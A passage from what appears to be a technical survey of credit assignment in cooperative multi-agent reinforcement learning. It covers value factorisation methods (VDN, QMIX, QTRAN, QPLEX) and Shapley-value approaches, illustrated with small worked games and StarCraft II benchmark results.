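On the one-corridor Fetch map, agents with separate networks still suffered from laziness, probably because an unskilled agent in a single corridor blocks a skilled one and so learns to stay out of the way. Agents that shared their weights and received role labels learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights caused trouble in Checkers, though, where one agent's rewards are ten times as large as the other's.

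Sunehag and colleagues also plotted the values of two agents with shared weights during a game of Fetch. Each agent's value generally rose shortly before its own pick-ups and deliveries. At one moment they highlight, agent 2's value jumps just before a delivery while agent 1's stays relatively flat. The network had therefore learned to tell the agents' deliveries apart without receiving separate rewards. But this was an easy case, because a single agent makes each delivery and the team's reward is the sum of the agents' points.

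### What a sum can learn

When contributions don't add up, no sum fits the team's returns exactly, and training settles on the closest one. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what each agent's value then becomes. They assume that training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm calculates a target $y(s, \mathbf{a})$ for every joint action in the data and finds the sum with the smallest average squared error. If all agents see the full state, the result is

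$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\left[y(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\left[y(s, \mathbf{a})\right] + w_i(s)$$

The first term is the average outcome when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they usually do in the data. The second is a baseline, equal to $(n-1)/n$ times the average outcome over everyone's actions. Adding up the first terms of all $n$ agents counts the team's average outcome $n$ times, so the baselines must together subtract it $n-1$ times for the total to count it once.

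The last term, $w_i(s)$, is an arbitrary offset that the data can't determine, because the offsets of all the agents add up to zero. In the additive game, if every joint action is equally common in the data and the offsets are zero, agent 1's values are 5.5 for working and −0.5 for idling, and agent 2's are 4.5 and 0.5. Adding 100 to both of agent 1's values and subtracting 100 from both of agent 2's would leave every prediction and every choice unchanged. An agent's contribution can therefore be judged only from the gap between its values for different actions, not from the size of those values.

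The theorem assumes that the agents chose their actions independently while collecting the data, with every action having a nonzero probability. It also assumes that each agent's observation is enough to identify the true state. Wang and colleagues think a general formula without these assumptions is unlikely. The second assumption fails in the mazes, where agents see only a few squares, so the theorem is only a rough guide to those experiments.

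The table shows the gap between working and idling for agents 1 and 2 in each of the three games. For comparison, it also shows their difference rewards when both work.

| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if each agent works 50% of the time | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Gap if each agent works 90% of the time | 6 and 4 | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Difference reward when both work | 6 and 4 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

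In the additive game, VDN recovers the true contributions whatever the agents do. With uniform data, where all joint actions are equally common, the both-needed and one-suffices games have the same gap between working and idling. Working earns an average of 5 and idling 0 in the first game, compared with 10 and 5 in the second. Someone who saw only the gap could not tell whether the team needs both agents or has one to spare.

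When teammates work 90% of the time, the gaps become 9 and 1, which correctly suggests that each agent is nearly indispensable in one game and nearly redundant in the other. As the agents become more reliable, the gaps approach the difference rewards. The games are the same, so this change comes entirely from the data.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an implicit version of the credit that COMA calculates, but COMA keeps the teammates' actual actions fixed, while VDN averages over their usual ones. COMA therefore gives no credit when both agents work in the one-suffices game. VDN's gap of 5 is what working is worth on average, so it doesn't show which agent caused a particular result.

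Averaging also doesn't get two agents that rarely work to work more. If each worker in the both-needed game lowers the team's reward by 2, they still learn to idle, as they did with the plain team reward.

### Values that grow without limit

The closest sum can also be wrong about the team's total. With uniform data, it predicts 7.5 for WW in the both-needed game and 12.5 in the one-suffices game, but the true reward is 10 in each game. In a task with many steps, such errors enter the next round's targets and can build up.

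Suppose the alarm in the one-suffices game keeps going off. Each time at least one robot switches it off, the team earns 1 and plays again, and if both idle, the run ends with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a team that always works has a return of 10. But in each round of training on uniform data, the sum overestimates WW by 25%, so the highest predicted value $M$ becomes

$$M_{\text{new}} = 1.25\,(1 + 0.9M) = 1.25 + 1.125M$$

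Starting from zero, $M$ rises to 1.25, 2.66 and 4.24, passes the true value of 10 in the sixth round and continues to grow without limit. $M$ grows without limit for any discount factor above 0.8, because $1.25\gamma$ is then above 1. Wang and colleagues constructed a different example, with two agents and two states, in which the values diverge from any starting point over the same range of discount factors. A VDN network also diverged on their example.

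Using data from the agents' current behaviour can prevent this. If each robot works 95% of the time, the overestimate of WW shrinks from 25% to 0.25%, and the values converge. Wang and colleagues prove that when agents explore rarely enough, at least one stable set of values produces the best policy. The guarantee is local, so agents that start far from the best policy may never reach it.

They also trained agents on recorded games from nine StarCraft II maps. An earlier VDN team had played these games while it was still learning. VDN did poorly when trained on them, while QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent team values that aren't a sum of the agents' individual values, did much better.

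### QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network called a mixer:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The condition on the right makes the mixer monotonic, meaning that raising an agent's own value never lowers the team's predicted value. QMIX enforces this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixer. A hypernetwork, like the one in LICA, produces these weights from the state and takes their absolute values. The state can raise or lower the prediction freely because it enters through the weights instead of as another input.

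A method of this kind must let agents choose separately without spoiling the joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement individual-global-max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\right)$$

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives a short proof for sums, based on the fact that no term can exceed its own maximum. For monotonic mixers, the proof in *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) changes one agent's action at a time. Switching an agent to an action with a higher individual value never lowers the team's value, so the agents end up at a best joint action, provided they break ties consistently.

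The two robots in the corridor must both keep left or both keep right. If the team earns 1 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, VDN gives left and right the same value on uniform data, and this tie may lead the robots to collide. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best monotonic fit breaks the tie. It predicts 1 for one of the matching choices and 1/3 for everything else, so both robots prefer the same side, though chance determines which one.

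IGM concerns the prediction, not the true return. If the mixer misjudges a joint action, the agents will agree perfectly on the wrong one.

#### The two-step game

The QMIX paper illustrates QMIX's advantage over VDN with a two-agent game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games they will play. In the safe game, they earn 7 whatever they do. In the other, their reward depends on both agents' actions, as the table shows. The learned values come from training with completely random actions.

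| Choices in the second game | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B and A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN's values are close to the theorem's −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Both methods find the best actions within this game, but VDN assigns them a value of only 6.51, so it chooses the safe game and earns 7, while QMIX earns 8. An error in the size of a value can lead to a worse choice at an earlier step even when the actions are ranked correctly.

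Rashid and colleagues tried several simpler mixers on the same game. One that used the state but could only take weighted sums earned 7, while one that ignored the state but had a hidden layer earned 8. On StarCraft II maps with different kinds of units, the mixer needed both the state and a hidden layer to do well. There, QMIX learned to use its close-combat units to block the enemy's while its ranged units fired from a safe distance.

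### Only the order of an agent's values counts

Individual values carry even less information with a mixer than in a sum. If QMIX multiplies both of agent 1's values by 1,000 and divides the mixer's weights on them by 1,000, the team's predicted values and every choice stay the same. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of an agent's values, if the mixer reverses it.

In the both-needed game, for example, each agent could have a value of 1 for working and 0 for idling, with a mixer that multiplies their product by 10. Agent 1's value for working could equally be 1,000 if the mixer multiplied the product by 0.01 instead, so the larger value would not mean that agent 1 contributes more.

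Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the individual values are, strictly speaking, "utility functions" and don't estimate a return. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because the agents have no individual rewards. A QMIX gap therefore shows only which action the agent prefers, whereas a VDN gap at least has a definite meaning once the data are known.

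### What the published mixer can fit

Working never lowers the team reward in any of the three games, so a general monotonic function can represent them all exactly, but the mixer that Rashid and colleagues used can't. They say that it can approximate any monotonic function, but it has a single hidden layer of 32 ELU units, and the slope of an ELU never falls as its input grows. Because the mixer's weights are also non-negative, raising one agent's value can never weaken the effect of raising another's.

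If both agents value working more than idling, the mixer's predictions must therefore satisfy

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(WW) - Q_{\text{tot}}(IW) \ge Q_{\text{tot}}(WI) - Q_{\text{tot}}(II)$$

This means agent 1's work must add at least as much when its teammate works as when its teammate is idle. In the additive game, it adds 6 in either case. In the both-needed game, it adds 10 beside a working teammate and 0 beside an idle one. In the one-suffices game, it adds 0 beside a working teammate and 10 beside an idle one, which breaks the rule. For that game, the closest fit to uniform data is an ordinary sum, which predicts 12.5 for WW, as VDN does.

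The two-step game doesn't show this limit, because its second game resembles the game in which both agents are needed. Rashid and colleagues later noted that, in practice, mixers represent only some monotonic functions. Redundant agents, a common source of idleness, are one of the cases they cannot represent.

### A game with a penalty for trying alone

Other games defeat monotonic functions altogether. Son and colleagues use one in which two agents each choose A, B or C:

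| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing A is best if the teammate also chooses A and worst if it doesn't. An agent should choose A only if its teammate does so more than three-eighths of the time. In data where actions are chosen uniformly at random, the teammate chooses A only a third of the time, so A looks worse on average than B or C.

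The best sum predicts the reward for each pair of actions as its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average. The average reward is −5.33 in the first row or column, −4 in each of the others and −4.44 overall. The prediction for A and A is therefore $-5.33 - 5.33 + 4.44 = -6.2$, while for the pairs worth 0 it is $-4 - 4 + 4.44 = -3.6$, so the agents choose a pair worth 0. A VDN network that Son and colleagues trained with random actions also ranked the best pair lower, predicting −5.42 for it and between −3.0 and −3.6 for the pairs worth 0.

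Their QMIX network also reached only 0, but this result is harder to explain. The next table compares four ways to fit the game. The squared error is the total over the nine action pairs, and the third row uses rounded predictions from the trained network.

| Fit | Both choose A | One chooses A | Neither chooses A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sum | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 455 |
| QMIX fit in *Weighted QMIX* | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
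| Trained QMIX network | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Best monotonic fit | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

In this game, the best monotonic fit chooses A, and the network failed because training stopped at a worse solution. *Weighted QMIX* argues that QMIX would choose wrongly even with perfect training, because it treats the fit with −12 as the best that a monotonic function can do. But that fit has a larger error than the trained network does.

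The general claim still holds for a slightly harsher game. If the penalties are −15 instead of −12, the fit that ranks A highest has a squared error of 450, while the best fit that ranks another action highest has an error of 423. Because the second error is lower, QMIX would learn the wrong action even with perfect training.

The same problem can make a whole team idle. Son and colleagues trained predators that earned a reward of 1 if at least two of them caught a prey together but were penalized if one caught it alone. With four predators and the penalty at either of its two larger values, teams trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

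### QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX

QTRAN learns the team's value with a separate, unrestricted network, $Q_{\text{jt}}$. The sum of the individual values no longer has to match it everywhere. If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action that the agents currently prefer, and $V$ is a learned correction that depends on their histories but not on their actions, QTRAN requires

$$\sum_i Q_i(a_i) + V - Q_{\text{jt}}(\mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

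The corrected sum equals the team value for the preferred joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ and is at least the team value for any other. Since $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ has the highest sum, no other joint action can have a higher team value.

In the game with penalties, a trained QTRAN network predicted 8.00 for the best pair of actions. When only one agent chose A, the sum of the agents' individual values was between 1.9 and 6.1 instead of −12, but the error did no harm because the sum stayed below 8. The individual values are again a poor guide to contributions, since the gap between A and B was 5.90 for one agent and 1.87 for the other even though the game is symmetric.

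QTRAN gives up some reliability in exchange, because it enforces its conditions with penalties in the training loss, which a trained network may break. Son and colleagues found that the inequality was often too loose to guide learning. Their stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, requires the corrected sum to be exact for at least one action of each agent, whatever the teammates do. With four predators and the largest penalty, the original version never earned a positive reward, while QTRAN-alt improved throughout training. Amato notes that both versions often do worse than later methods, and that the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every function that does.

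Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but weights the errors in its fit differently. Ideally, the error for the best joint action has a weight of 1, and every other error has a smaller weight $\alpha$. In the game with penalties of −15, setting $\alpha$ to one half is enough to make the best fit choose A, with a weighted error of 225, compared with 353 for the best fit in which both agents avoid A. Rashid and colleagues prove that some positive $\alpha$ works for any set of team values.

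The method's predictions for inferior actions become less accurate, and it needs to know which joint action is best. A large team has too many joint actions to check, so the practical version learns an unrestricted critic and compares other actions with the agents' current choice. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this version can't stay with the best action, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

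QPLEX instead makes the combination flexible enough to represent any team value that satisfies IGM. In the form that Sun and colleagues give, it is

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

Here $A_i$ is 0 for agent $i$'s preferred action and negative for its others, so any other choice lowers the predicted value. The size of the drop depends on the weight $\lambda_i$, which can vary with all the agents' actions.

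Suppose that in the game with penalties of −12, both agents have an $A_i$ of 0 for A and −1 for B or C, and the $V_i$ add up to 8. If one agent switches from A to B or C, the reward falls by 20, so its weight must be 20. If both switch, the reward falls by only 8, so their weights must add up to 8. They could be 4 and 4, or 1 and 7. QPLEX fits the game exactly with either pair, so the division of credit when both switch is arbitrary.

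QPLEX's flexibility comes with a larger network, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not scale well. They prove that a method able to represent every IGM function converges to the best policy, but only if each round of training finds the best possible fit, which gradient-based training does not guarantee.

### Getting stuck, and getting out

Tao and colleagues study what happens when agents start with the wrong preferences. They call a joint action a stable point if agents that prefer it still prefer it after training from that starting point. Several inferior joint actions can be stable points for QPLEX. For example, if both agents prefer B in the game with penalties, QPLEX can't give the best pair a higher value than their current choice. With uniform data, the closest fit it can make assigns 4 to both pairs, halfway between their actual payoffs of 0 and 8, so the agents may keep choosing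 B.

Their remedy, multi-round value factorisation, trains in several rounds. After each round, it subtracts the value of the current choice from every joint action's value and replaces negative results with zero. If the first round ends at a pair worth 0, only the pair worth 8 still offers a gain, and the penalties of −12 become 0. An agent is no longer penalised for choosing A alone, so even a simple sum would now favour A. The method needs repeated training, and each round must find an improvement if one exists. Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on predator-prey tasks and StarCraft.

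Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monotonicity* that the mixer needs no restriction. The obvious risk is that the mixer predicts correctly but the agents still choose the wrong actions. In the both-needed game, this happens if each agent has a value of 0 for working and 1 for idling, and the mixer calculates $10(1-Q_1)(1-Q_2)$. Every prediction is then correct, but both agents idle. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such fits exist and can result from training on uniform data. But they claim to prove that when agents mostly choose their preferred actions, these fits are unstable and training escapes them.

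The proof can't be right as it stands. It treats these fits as saddle points, where some small change lowers the training loss. But the loss is a weighted average of squared errors, so at any perfect fit it is already at its minimum of zero. The approach may still work, since Hu and colleagues report that unrestricted mixers reliably found the best actions in matrix games and outperformed monotonic ones elsewhere. This may be because agents exploring in this way rarely arrive at a misleading fit.

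*Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which uses a QMIX mixer to train teams of language models that choose how to communicate with each other, also claims that training converges "under standard assumptions". This claim needs caution. The usual proof for Q-learning depends on each update bringing any two sets of values closer together, which guarantees a single end point. Rashid and colleagues had already shown that QMIX lacks this property, since the corridor game has two equally good fits. The paper's other guarantee, that agents choosing separately will maximise the mixer's prediction, does hold.

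## Shapley values

In QMIX and QPLEX, the size of an agent's value has no fixed meaning, so it doesn't show how much of the team reward the agent earned. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each agent a share of the team reward, and the shares add up to the whole reward.

An agent's Shapley value is the change in the team reward when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join an empty team one at a time. The average is needed because the change can depend on who joined earlier. In the one-suffices game, the first agent to join adds 10 and the other adds nothing. Each agent comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

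Let $v(C)$ be the reward that a subteam $C$ would earn without the other agents. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

The bracket is what agent $i$ adds to subteam $C$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before agent $i$.

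| | Additive | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2 alone | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Both agents | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley values | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Difference rewards | 6 and 4 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

A difference reward is what an agent adds when it joins last. If the team needs everyone, whoever joins last adds the entire reward. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use this case to show that a team can't always give its members their full marginal contributions. Averaging over the orders in which agents join solves that problem, but it produces the same Shapley values in the both-needed and one-suffices games, although each agent is essential in the first and redundant in the second.

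### The axioms

Shapley derived his formula from a few requirements, called axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the team earns, minus anything it would earn with every agent absent.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that would add the same amount to every subteam receive the same share.
- **Nullity:** an agent that adds nothing to any subteam receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the team reward is the sum of two rewards, an agent's share is the sum of its shares of each.

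Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three because its efficiency axiom includes nullity. An equal split violates only nullity, and difference rewards violate only efficiency.

Linearity also makes some games easier to solve. The one-suffices game equals an additive game in which each agent contributes 10, minus the both-needed game. Each agent's share is therefore $10 - 5 = 5$.

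### One essential agent and two substitutes

Suppose agent 1 unlocks a storeroom, and either agent 2 or agent 3 can carry out the crate inside. The team earns 10 if agent 1 and at least one of the others work, and in this case all three do.

Agent 1 adds the 10 in four of the six orders. In the other two, agent 1 joins first and the next agent to join adds the 10, so agents 2 and 3 each add it once. Agent 1's Shapley value is therefore $10 \times 4/6 = 6.67$, and the others have $10 \times 1/6 = 1.67$ each.

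| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain average over subteams | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The difference rewards happen to add up to 10 here, but they give agents 2 and 3 nothing, even though the team would fail if both were absent.

The plain average (the Banzhaf value) gives equal weight to each of the four subteams an agent could join, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to each subteam size. When VDN fits its additive model to uniform data, it learns the same gaps as the plain average. With two agents the two averages are equal, so VDN's gaps on uniform data matched the Shapley values in the three games.

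### Incentives for redundant and essential agents

Shares that sum to the team reward can still be poor incentives. Suppose each agent that works lowers the team reward by 2. The table shows what an agent receives under each signal for working when its teammate also works. Under either signal, it would receive 0 for idling.

| | Both-needed | One-suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 8 | −2 |
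| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

In the one-suffices game, the difference reward discourages the redundant agent from working. The Shapley value instead gives that agent 3 for working, so both agents work and the team earns 6 instead of 8. The redundant agent gains by reducing its teammate's share from 8 to 3.

In the both-needed game, the Shapley value gives agents too little reward for working. An agent benefits from working only if its teammate works more than 40% of the time, compared with 20% under the difference reward. Agents that start out mostly idle are therefore more likely to stay idle.

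If work costs the team nothing, the Shapley value's payment to a redundant agent can be useful, because it keeps a trained replacement available.

Rewarding agents by their Shapley values can draw them to the wrong task. Suppose a team earns 10 if either of its two robots switches off an alarm and 4 if either fetches a box, and each robot can do only one task. If both go to the alarm, each receives 5, so neither will switch to the box for 4, and the team earns 10 instead of 14. With difference rewards, a robot would receive 0 for duplicating its teammate's work and 4 for fetching the box.

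*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) bounds such losses for a class of games in which each player chooses a group and each group splits its profit by a Shapley-like rule. With $n$ players, the highest possible total profit is at most $2 - 1/n$ times the total in any equilibrium. For two robots the bound is 1.5, and the ratio in the alarm example is 1.4.

A guaranteed pure equilibrium, in which no agent chooses its action at random, is a reason to accept some loss when the shares have to add up. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that, among rules whose shares add up, only Shapley values and their weighted versions provide this guarantee in every game. However, *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that a standard Shapley-based rule may have no pure equilibrium when agents have private costs and the payments must stay within a budget.

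In cooperative training, the agents' rewards don't have to add up to what the team earned, so the efficiency property of Shapley values is useful for dividing up a result but isn't needed for good incentives.

### Counting subteams and defining absence

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ subteams, including the empty one. Three agents have 8 subteams and 20 agents have 1,048,576. The usual way to avoid evaluating them all is to sample a few orders at random, which gives the right shares on average but adds noise. In the storeroom example, agent 2 adds 10 in one order out of six and nothing in the others. With five samples, the standard error of its estimated share is 1.67, as large as the share.

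Shapley values also depend on what an absent agent is assumed to do. If absent agents idle, each agent's share is 5 in the both-needed game and in the one-suffices game. If absent agents instead work half the time at random, each agent's share is 3.75 in the both-needed game and 1.25 in the one-suffices game. The shares are smaller because they divide only what the team earns beyond its average with both agents absent, which is 2.5 in the both-needed game and 7.5 in the one-suffices game. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that different reference actions define different kinds of credit.

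*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison by Heuillet and colleagues of three stand-ins for an absent agent: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying a random teammate's action. Doing nothing approximated the true Shapley value most closely.

When the simulator can't replay a run with some agents absent, a learned critic has to estimate what each subteam would earn, even though it learns from runs with the whole team present.

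### Shapley Q-value

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm called SQDDPG. For each agent, it samples orders in which the agents could join the team and uses a network to estimate what that agent adds to those who joined before it. The network receives the state and the actions of the agent and those before it, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. The average of these estimates is the agent's Shapley Q-value, and the agent adjusts its policy to increase it.

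Training constrains only the sum of the agents' values, which should equal the team reward plus the discounted sum of their next values. As with VDN, many different ways of dividing that sum among the agents can meet this requirement, and the target contains no information about what a smaller team would earn. The values may therefore add up correctly without being Shapley values.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that if each agent maximises its own Shapley value, the team reaches its highest total. They assume convexity, here meaning that separate groups earn at least as much together as apart. This is false when agents are redundant. In the one-suffices game, each agent earns 10 alone, so the pair would have to earn at least 20 to meet the assumption. They acknowledge that convexity can't be guaranteed in applications, so the team may not reach the best total.

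Other researchers have criticised the method's use of agent orderings. Li, Kuang and colleagues object that it assumes agents act one after another, and Zhou and colleagues object that it needs a scheduler that can observe everything. These objections apply more to the theory than to the algorithm, which has all agents act at once and uses the orderings only to calculate credit.

In one of the three tasks tested, three agents moved to three targets. SQDDPG learned faster than the other methods, and sampling more orders made it faster still. In another task, three predators chased a prey, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked whether predators closer to the prey received more credit. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. A correlation of 0.32 means that closeness explains about a tenth of the variation in credit. Closeness is also a rough measure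 of contribution, because the team reward depends only on the nearest predator.

In the third task, cars had to cross road junctions without colliding. SQDDPG succeeded in 87.0% of episodes on the hard version, compared with 85.3% for COMA and 84.2% for MADDPG, which gives each agent a central critic. On the easy version, MADDPG did slightly better. The results include no margin of error, so these small differences are weak evidence.

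### Shapley counterfactual credits

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train an ordinary central critic and calculate the contributions from its predictions:

1. For each agent, the algorithm samples a set of teammates and replaces their actions with zeros.
2. It compares the critic's prediction for the agent's real action with its prediction when that action is also zero.
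3. It repeats this for five sampled sets and averages the results to get the agent's credit.
4. The agent's own network learns to predict this credit, and the agent usually chooses the action with the highest prediction.

Unlike SQDDPG's contributions, these credits all come from one function fitted to the team's returns. But no unit can take an all-zero action, so the critic's training data contain no examples of what follows one. The agents also maximise their own shares, which could lead both robots to the alarm in the earlier example.

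Because the sampling is separate for each agent, the credits may not add up exactly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling can slightly violate efficiency and symmetry.

They tested the method on six StarCraft II maps. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | COMA | SQDDPG | Shapley counterfactual credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 100 | 96 | 65 | 99 |
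| 8m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 1c3s5z | 85 | 90 | 15 | 2 | 60 |
| 3s5z | 69 | 67 | 3 | 1 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The method did best on the last two maps, where some units have to shield others. It fell well behind VDN and QMIX on 1c3s5z. Li and colleagues think individual skill matters more than cooperation on that map because every unit should attack the same powerful enemy first.

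An ablation removed the averaging over sets of teammates to isolate the effect of Shapley values. Averaging helped on 3m and 8m but not on 2s3z, though it made learning more stable. The comparison didn't include the two maps with the largest gains, so those gains could come from other parts of the method.

### SHAQ

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, combine Shapley values with Q-learning. Their method predicts the team's value as a weighted sum of the agents' values:

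$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i \delta_i(s, a_i)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The weight $\delta_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ takes its preferred action. For other actions, a network calculates the weight from the state, the agent's own value and the average values of sampled groups of teammates. If every weight were 1, the method would be VDN.

According to the paper's theory, when all $n$ agents act optimally, each receives exactly $1/n$ of the team's value. The paper describes this equal split as extremely fair, but it isn't the Shapley value. In the additive game, it gives each agent 5, while their Shapley values are 6 and 4. It would also give an equal share to an agent that adds nothing, which violates nullity.

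The theory subtracts an offset $b_i$ from each agent's share of the team's value to account for such agents. But it also requires every offset to be at least zero and a sum of the offsets with positive weights to equal zero, so every offset must be zero and the correction has no effect.

The examples of learned credits are also hard to interpret. In one StarCraft battle, an agent out of range and facing away from the enemy had a value of 0.84, which Wang, Gu and colleagues consider close to zero. When all the agents acted optimally, their values were nearly equal, but VDN, QMIX and QPLEX also produced nearly equal values. Similar units that share one network may get similar values with any of these methods.

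In a task with eight predators and eight prey, SHAQ learned to hunt at every tested penalty for attacking alone. With five runs per method, it beat every other method on five of the six harder StarCraft II maps in the main results. On the sixth, a version of weighted QMIX did better. These results suggest that the additional weights improve on VDN, but they don't show that the learned credits are Shapley values.

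### A cheaper measure of agent importance

Mahjoub and colleagues use credit to examine trained teams instead of training them. Their measure, Agent Importance, averages an agent's difference reward over the $T$ steps of an evaluation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - r_{t,-i}\right)$$

Here $r_{t,-i}$ is the reward at step $t$ if agent $i$ does nothing. At each step, the program copies the simulator once for each agent and runs the copy with that agent idle. A team of 20 therefore needs 20 extra simulated steps per step, while calculating exact Shapley values for a single step took about two hours.

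They compared Agent Importance with Shapley values on a simulated warehouse and a food-gathering game, which also record each agent's own reward. Agent Importance correlated strongly with both the Shapley values and the individual rewards, although the Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more consistently. When the agents in the food game had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them correctly.

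The correlation between Agent Importance and Shapley values may not hold in every task. Warehouse deliveries largely add up, as in the additive game, where the two measures agree exactly. In the one-suffices game, Agent Importance would give each worker 0 instead of the Shapley value of 5.

Mahjoub and colleagues then used the measure to study why some methods outperform others. In the food game, agents trained without shared network weights contributed unequally, and a few dominated the teams trained with independent Q-learning and VDN. Teams with shared weights contributed more evenly and performed better. This pattern is consistent with lazy agents, but the comparison shows only one training run per method.

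An agent can have a low importance score without being lazy. On one StarCraft map, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. They earn no reward for the rest of the battle, so a measure based on immediate rewards can rate them as unimportant even if their sacrifice helped the team win. An idle agent may also get in its teammates' way, so having an agent do nothing isn't quite the same as removing it from the team.

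### Newer uses

Some newer methods learn the shares by enforcing the axioms directly instead of estimating the value of every subteam. This may avoid the instability of learning many subteam values. *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) use this approach to train agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. Enforcing only efficiency and symmetry would not be enough, because an equal split satisfies both.

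*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides credit over time by treating the actions in a run as the players. It works out what would have happened if some actions had been different, while keeping the random events consistent with the actual run.

The same redundancy problem arises in language-model training. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies Shapley values to a model's several answers to one question. Removing one of two duplicate answers changes nothing, so a difference reward would give both zero, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method for teams of language models that is named after Shapley, but the method scores each worker by removing it once from the full team, which amounts to a difference reward.

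## How the methods compare in tests

Most benchmarks record only the team's return or win rate. They can show whether dividing credit improves performance, but not whether the credits are right, because a method can train better teams without measuring its agents' contributions correctly.

### The standard tests

Most of the StarCraft II maps in the earlier experiments come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in program. To win, agents have to learn tactics such as attacking one enemy at a time or luring enemies into a chase while staying out of reach. On the corridor map, six units must block a narrow passage against 24 enemies.

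Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released two tests with sparser rewards. In Level-Based Foraging, agents and food items have levels, and a group can collect an item if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Some items therefore resemble the one-suffices game, and others resemble the both-needed game. In Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and return them. They earn a reward only for a complete delivery, and each robot sees only a 3×3 area.

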